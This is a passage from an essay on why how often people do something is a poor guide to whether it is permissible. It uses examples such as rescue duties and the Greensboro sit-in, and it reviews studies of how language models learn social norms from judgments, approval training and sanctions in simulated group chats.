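| **Rare** | Helps a customer who collapses | Lets a person in pain go ahead | Pushes in front of someone |

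If somebody collapses at the pharmacy, the nearest customer ought to help or call for help if she can do so safely. This may happen once in several thousand visits, so 100 stories will probably contain no example. A learner that treated absent acts as forbidden would walk past the person and continue to the counter. Under the first Quixote rule, the learner would lose a point for stopping to help.

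Dividing the number of times people helped by the number of opportunities would be useful if the stories included enough emergencies. If people helped in nine of ten, the learner could learn that helping is typical when someone collapses. But if each person in a large crowd assumed someone else would call an ambulance, help might come in only three of ten cases. The duty to help would be just as strong, and the lower frequency would reflect how often people failed to meet it.

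A rare duty can also override a common one. In a study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, 83 percent of participants said they would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the sidewalk ahead. This doesn't show that they considered it a duty, and driving through would be wrong if it endangered someone crossing. The law is an unreliable guide here too. Ignoring a dying man wrongs him both in Germany, which can punish a person who fails to give reasonable help in an emergency, and in the US, where most states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger.

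### The Greensboro sit-in

A learner that judges acts by how common they are might avoid some errors by also recording what people approve of. Nearly everyone approves of helping a person who collapses, and most people disapprove of drivers who trap others, so the learner would judge those acts correctly. But it would have misjudged the 1960 Greensboro lunch counter sit-in, which was both unusual and widely disapproved of.

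On February 1, 1960, four Black students from a local college sat down at the Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for coffee. The store sold goods to Black customers but let only white customers sit at the counter. The staff refused to serve the students, who stayed in their seats until the store closed. More students joined them over the following days, and similar protests spread to other Southern cities, where police arrested many of the participants. Woolworth's began serving Black customers at the Greensboro counter that July.

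The students entered, sat down and ordered, as customers do in Schank's restaurant script. Under a script that recorded only the role of "customer", their behavior would be typical and the refusal to serve them would be the departure. Adding race to the script would reverse this, because Black customers at that counter almost never sat down and the staff's refusal was the expected response. Better data about local practice would therefore have made a frequency-based learner worse at judging whether the students' behavior was permissible.

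Adding approval would not have fixed this. Segregation was both a common practice and an injunctive norm among white people in the town, and those who broke it faced hostility and the threat of arrest. A program trained on the judgments of the store's managers and seated customers would have labeled the sit-in improper as confidently as the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* labels a boy's leaving his toys on the floor improper.

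Surveying more people would not settle whether the Greensboro students were entitled to be served. A broader survey might have found more support for the protest than one conducted at the counter, since many Black residents and some white ones approved of it. But whose opinions to count is itself a moral question, and Black residents were a minority in Greensboro and in the country. The students would have had just as good a claim to be served coffee if the broader survey had also gone against them.

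A more serious argument against the students is that an owner may usually decide who stays on his property, and staying after he asks you to leave is usually wrong. The students also occupied seats that other customers wanted. But the store had invited the public in and was willing to sell to the students at its other counters. It wronged them by excluding them from the seats because of their race, and they responded by sitting quietly and asking for the same service as anyone else. The inconvenience to other customers was small compared with that wrong, and the store could have ended it by serving the students.

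What the students did was permissible, and most people today would call it admirable. It was probably not required of them, given the danger. Later approval doesn't explain why it was permissible, because it was already permissible on the first afternoon, before that approval existed. Ordering coffee at that counter was also permissible for Black customers before it began to be common in July. A learner that updated its judgment only as frequencies and attitudes changed would have judged the store to be right until the students had won.

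### Who pays for each mistake

Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, but they seldom do equal harm. Let *p* be the probability that an act is permissible, *H* the harm of allowing it if it is wrong, and *R* the harm of refusing it if it is permissible. Allowing the act does less expected harm when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*)

Suppose a deli customer asks to skip the line because he urgently needs sugar. Refusing him does 50 units of harm if he is telling the truth, and letting him go ahead does 5 units of harm to the people in line if he is lying. The clerk should let him go ahead if the probability that he is telling the truth exceeds 5/55, or about 0.09. For a rolling stop, suppose a needless full stop does 1 unit of harm and rolling through when it is dangerous does 1,000. A car should roll through only if the probability that doing so is permissible exceeds 99.9 percent.

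In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a common act had a 0.98 probability of being permissible, and a rare one had a 0.87 probability. A learner with no other information should therefore stop at the sign, though rolling is common, and let the customer have his sugar, though the request is rare. If it followed frequency alone, it would do the opposite.

The formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. When a learner copies a common wrong, the people it copies benefit, and the harm often falls on people who didn't contribute to the record. For example, a car learns to drive from videos supplied by drivers, not by the cyclists at crossings. Similarly, a customer who double-parks may write a story about her errand, but the driver she trapped was visiting the bakery next door and wouldn't be writing about the same errand.

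A learner that is too strict harms people with unusual needs. In DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' study, a family earned one dollar too much to qualify for welfare benefits, and 79 percent of participants would have approved immediate delivery anyway. A designer can ignore such families and still get a high average score, because there are few of them.

One argument for strictness is that it protects people from favoritism. Clerks who can make exceptions may make them for people they like, and the foreigners whom the small-town pharmacist serves last would be better off if he always followed the order of the line.

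But human clerks vary in strictness. If 73 percent of clerks would accept the torn shirt and their decisions are independent, a customer who tries two of them has only about a 7 percent chance of being refused by both. If the shop uses the same model at every branch and the model always refuses such returns, trying other branches won't help her.

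## What judgments and sanctions teach language models that frequency does not

The 100 pharmacy stories record what customers did but include very little about what anyone thought of it. Language models learn from much more varied text, in which people also complain about double-parking, ask strangers whether they were wrong to skip a line, and tell children to wait their turn. A model can therefore learn how people judge an act as well as how often they do it. Developers add to this evidence by deliberately collecting judgments and by training models on the responses people prefer. People can also sanction a model in use, for example by ignoring or mocking it when it breaks their group's rules.

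In principle, each kind of evidence separates things that a frequency leaves together, but each also has its own blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can separate | What it leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgments | Common acts that people condemn from common acts they accept | What people approve of and what is permissible |
| Approval training | Responses that evaluators like from responses they dislike | How common an act is and how much evaluators like the response that contains it |
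| Sanctions | Rules that a group enforces from habits its members happen to have | Fair rules and unfair ones |

### Collections of judgments

Early work in this area relied on datasets that researchers built for the purpose, much as others used the labels in *Goofus & Gallant*. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had online workers write about 292,000 rules of thumb about short descriptions of everyday situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Workers also labeled how good or bad the act was, whether it was legal, how much social pressure people feel about it, and how many people would agree with the rule. They marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms or advice, or only described how things are.

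A script contains none of these distinctions. A worker could record that double-parking is bad and illegal and that nearly everyone would agree, and none of those labels would change because 30 customers do it. But the workers are guessing how many people would agree, and such guesses can be wrong, as those of the American students and the Saudi men were.

*NormBank* (2023), by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, ties about 155,000 judgments to particular settings and roles. It can record that people expect a pharmacist, but not a customer, to walk behind the counter. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, introduced Delphi, the system that did so badly at judging who may skip a line. Delphi learned from judgments in several datasets, including *Social Chemistry 101*. When a user describes an act, it replies with a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong".

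| Source | Main labels | Closest meaning | What the labels merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Chemistry 101* | Very bad to very good, with "expected/OK" in the middle | What a worker approves of | Acts that people expect and acts they merely accept |
| *NormBank* | Expected, okay, unexpected | What a worker expects in a setting | Odd acts and wrong ones |
| Delphi | Good, discretionary, bad | What the people behind the data approve of | Bad manners and moral wrongs |

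"Okay" and "discretionary" come closest to "permissible". They can apply to an act that is rare but harmless, such as paying for medicine in small coins, whereas frequency cannot show that such an act is permissible. "Unexpected" is less useful because a worker could reasonably apply it both to reading another customer's prescription aloud and to reciting poetry, although only the first wrongs anybody. The word "surprising" caused the same confusion in the labels for *Plotto*. Even a label of "okay" is somebody's opinion that an act is permissible, and that opinion can be mistaken.

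### The dispute over Delphi

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticized Delphi, arguing that pooling many people's moral opinions does not produce ethics. Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is" applies to counts of opinions as much as to counts of acts. Pooling also hides disagreement, because a verdict can be worded the same way whether nearly everyone shares it or only a narrow majority does.

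For example, if a small-town pharmacy serves foreigners last, collecting more judgments from its regular customers would only make a model more confident that the practice is fine.

Delphi's developers replied that it describes people's moral judgments and has no moral authority. In a later paper, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), they present it as a system that predicts the judgments of people in the United States. They also argue that machines already make choices with moral consequences, so developers need some way to teach them what people consider wrong. They justify their method by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 starting from judgments about particular cases and looking for principles that explain them. They accept that a system may also need principles imposed from above to correct the biases in people's judgments.

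The reply is fair as an account of what Delphi does. But users may still read a bare "it's wrong" as a moral verdict, since it doesn't mention whose opinion it predicts. Rawls also gives the method less support than it may seem. He wanted only the considered judgments of competent people who had nothing to gain from the answer, and a worker who spends a few seconds on one sentence may not have thought about it carefully. The critics' argument also has limits. Independent agreement can be evidence of what is right, so a collection of verdicts can be useful to someone who doesn't treat it as final.

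### Predicting what people call appropriate

Models no longer need a special dataset to predict everyday judgments. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating of each scenario.

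GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, the model still did better than 553 of the 555 participants. Three later models came close, with Gemini 2.5 Pro outperforming 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

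The comparison favors the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks that singing on a bus is appropriate may know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a standard they think others share. This is plausible for belching in an elevator but less so for behavior on which people know opinions differ. A fairer comparison would have asked the participants to guess the average too, as the economists did in Riyadh.

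High accuracy also doesn't prove that a model can distinguish approval from frequency. People tend to do what others find appropriate, so a model that turned frequencies into ratings might score well. The researchers did not measure how often people do these things. A proper test would need many acts whose frequency doesn't match their approval, such as double-parking and giving up one's place.

GPT-4.5's largest errors included estimating 2.73 for reading in church, which participants rated 6.43 on average, and 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which they rated 7.72. Written descriptions of either act are probably scarce, so perhaps the model rated them low because they are unusual, the mistake a frequency-based learner makes with rare permissible acts. But rarity can't explain all the errors, because people also seldom write about running in their own rooms, and GPT-4.5 rated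 that too high, at 8.03 against participants' 5.15. The models also tended to make the same errors, so a user who asked several of them would not get independent opinions.

The "appropriate" scale also combines manners, convention and harm, and no point on it separates wrong acts from merely awkward ones. Kissing at the movies averaged 4.57, which could mean that most people are lukewarm about it or that they are divided.

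### Whose approval a model predicts

Approval depends on who is judging, and a model that predicts American ratings well may do badly elsewhere. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating each of 90 societies gave to each of 150 everyday scenarios. The ratings came from a survey of 25,422 people, who used a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

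The researchers checked the size of the differences between societies with a ratio:

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

The spread is the standard deviation, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the model got the size of the differences right. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49. If societies typically differed by one point over bargaining in a restaurant, a model with such a ratio would make them differ by less than half a point.

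The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The mean correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match, and only between 0.26 and 0.40 after correcting for noise in the data. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over behavior that some consider vulgar. If so, text has the same gap as the pharmacy stories, whose writers skip what seems too ordinary to mention.

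Asking in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were an especially clean comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between them in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the US estimates were the second closest. A user who asks whether something is acceptable without naming a society is therefore likely to get the model's estimate of American opinion.

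The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70 percent of respondents were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its estimates hardly improved.

Underestimating these differences matters most when an act is wrong only because it breaks a local convention or would offend the people present. A traveler who relied on a model to decide whether to keep his shoes on in someone's home could insult his hosts. Underestimating them matters less for double-parking, since a trapped driver has much the same complaint in any country.

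### What approval training changes

Developers usually turn a base model into an aligned one by training it on examples of good responses and on people's preferences between responses. A standard theoretical result describes the best outcome of one common form of this training:

aligned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward represents how much evaluators like a response, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

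Suppose a base model that writes stories about the pharmacy has the customer double-park in 30 percent of them and use the car park in the rest. If evaluators score the car park one point higher and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the car park by e², or about 7.4, and double-parking falls to about 5 percent. Suppose also that the base model has a customer give up a place to a person in pain in 1 percent of the stories where this could happen. If evaluators prefer the kindness by one point, its share rises to about 7 percent. Training has moved both numbers in the right direction, but the wrong act and the kind one are now almost equally common. Each new number still depends partly on the original frequency, so nobody could tell from the 7 percent alone whether people rarely do the act or dislike it.

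Judging a response is different from judging the conduct it describes. Evaluators may prefer a vivid story about a bank robbery to a dull one about a visit to the bank without approving of robbery.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether approval training makes models worse at predicting what people do. They compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value over time. In the persuasion games, a seller described a product and a buyer decided whether to trust the description. The games also included price negotiations and ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

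For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far. They didn't ask it to write an answer but read off the probability it gave to each available choice. With two choices, the prediction was:

P(accept) = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

They then correlated each model's predictions with the players' choices, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out comparisons where either model gave less than 80 percent of its probability to the available choices, or where both predicted badly. Two further datasets covered games played only once and choices between lotteries.

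| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds. The prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models also won about five times as often as aligned ones whichever format both received. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help either, as base models then won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

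The result seems to depend on the history of play. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. As a game goes on, people punish opponents who treated them badly and return favors to those who treated them well. Shapira and colleagues suggest that aligned models give too little probability to bluffing and retaliation because evaluators reward cooperative and fair responses. This fits the finding that aligned models' answers about everyday quantities shift toward an ideal more often than base models' answers do.

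The word "normative" in the paper's title can mislead, because the researchers explain their results by what evaluators approve of but, in the one-shot games, measured closeness to a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only her own. Aligned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average and base models' at 0.28. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, which helps explain why aligned models predicted them better.

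A Nash equilibrium is a standard of rational self-interest. For the two customers at the pharmacy counter, who face a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both to push. A model that moved toward it would move away from what the other customers approve of and what is permissible. In the lottery problems, a person chooses between two gambles for herself and wrongs nobody either way. The study therefore gives good evidence that approval training changes which behavior models predict, but it doesn't show that aligned models have learned which acts are permissible. The researchers also didn't ask anyone what they approved of in these games, so the proposed link to approval remains an inference.

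All the models had publicly available weights, because developers of closed models rarely release the base version. The players' opponents were language models, though the players either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible. The 235 comparisons overlap because many of the models belong to the same families, but no family showed a consistent advantage for aligned models across the repeated games.

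### Silence as a sanction

On the sanction account of norms, a newcomer can learn a group's rules by noticing what its members penalize. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built a small community of language models to test whether a model can learn this way. Two established members, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer, running on Google's small Gemma 3 4B, answers the questions better if it can read their reasoning.

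The members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm. The researchers wrote 48 deliberately pointless norms so that a model could not already know them from its training. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another requires a message to begin with the invented word "gramblix", and a third requires the word "true" exactly twice. If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." without explaining why. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then gradually takes part more.

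A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten discussions answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers ran it on a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They then gave the newcomer a helper, a second model that studied the transcripts and edited each message before it went out. One version only made the message resemble the members' messages. The other three first wrote down the norm they inferred, and one of these compared the members' messages with the newcomer's refused ones.

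The choice of helper made a large difference. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, the newcomer followed the norm about 69 percent of the time on average, compared with about 35 percent with each of two other models in that role. The version that only imitated, without stating a rule, did best overall. Some failures had little to do with recognizing norms. The newcomer followed norms about adding a symbol or a fixed phrase 61 percent of the time and norms about exact counts 17 percent of the time, probably because counting words is hard for these models even when they know the rule.

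#### Harmless habits

In the experiment most relevant to scripts, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced. In one discussion the norm was to use the lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The helper concluded that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a model followed the norm, the more habits it copied. Many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Helpers designed to pay attention to refusals still copied the habits, but somewhat less.

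The newcomer had two ways to tell the norm from the habits. Even counting who did what would have helped, because all the members followed the norm while each habit belonged to an individual. The newcomer could also have left out the star and kept the lightning bolt. If the others still answered, the star was not required. A newcomer that copies everything gets answers and so never runs this test.

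Copying everything can be sensible when it has no drawback. A guest at an unfamiliar ceremony who stands, bows and sits whenever her neighbor does will offend nobody, even if some of the neighbor's movements aren't part of the ceremony. The researchers therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited each message to 200 words, told the newcomer and its helper about the limit, and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or working through at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that dropped these habits would have had plenty of room for the norm and an answer.

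Instead, performance fell for nearly every combination of helper and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest helper, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and neglected what mattered. Their evidence is indirect, since they infer the copying mainly from the fall in performance, which was especially steep for the models that had copied most when copying carried no penalty. Transcripts full of sonnets may also have distracted the models from the norm.

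Children also copy pointless actions, but more selectively than the models do. According to developmental research cited by Wynn and colleagues, children copy these actions because they think the actions are norms, and preschoolers copy fewer of them when copying has a downside. The comparison is suggestive, though the children watched people handle objects and the models read text.

The experiment has other limits. The newcomer was a very small model, and the strongest helper was far smaller than the largest models available. The norms were artificial, and the members never gave a reason for their silence, whereas a pharmacist who refuses to serve someone who has cut in line will usually tell him to go to the back.

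Learning better from refusals would also not show a model whether the rules behind them are just. A learner that perfectly understood the refusals at the Greensboro lunch counter would have known which seats the store kept for white customers, but not that the store was wrong to reserve them.

### Mockery in a group chat

Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, used norms closer to ordinary life. They placed a model in a group chat with three or four other participants, also played by a language model, who followed a norm without stating it. In one type of chat, students who have just received their grades respond to bad news with dark jokes, so earnest sympathy is out of place. The other participants give the tested model a chance to break the norm and penalize it if it does, for example by complaining directly or making fun of it. Six models each went through 1,000 chats of up to eight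 turns.

A model "repaired" a breach if it apologized, took back what it had said or changed its tone within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 84.3 percent of the relevant chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7 percent. Four models with publicly available weights or from smaller developers ranged from 57.6 to 71.9 percent. Models responded to direct complaints more often (80.4 percent) than to mockery (61.4 percent).

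But an apology is weak evidence of learning, because a model that apologizes whenever somebody criticizes it will score well without learning what it did wrong. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also checked whether models that had seen more examples of the norm before their first breach made fewer breaches afterward. They found this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7 (correlation −0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but no clear effect in the other four models. This is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. A model that already tends to follow a norm will tend to breach it late, after many examples, and rarely breach it again, whether or not it learned anything from the examples.

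Models complied 99 percent of the time when a group wanted members to address each other informally, but only 64 percent of the time when it wanted formality. Their usual manner as chat assistants seems to have outweighed what the participants in that chat were doing.

Strong models appear to do better here than in the debate experiment, but the tests differ. Models could have learned conventions about jokes and forms of address from text, but not the practice of beginning a message with "gramblix". The chats also contained no harmless habits planted as noise, so a model would not have lost points for copying everything it saw. Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, both played the other participants and judged the transcripts, which Jacniacki and Bilski admit may have favored Gemini 3.1 Pro.

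The researchers also caution that the benchmark doesn't measure moral judgment. A student who responds to a friend's bad grade with sympathy does nothing wrong, even in a chat where everyone else jokes, and the friend may be glad of it. They warn that agents that learn a group's norms well may also learn its cruelty. If the members of a chat mocked anyone who objected to a vicious joke, a model that stopped objecting would count as having repaired its breach, and one that kept objecting would score lower.
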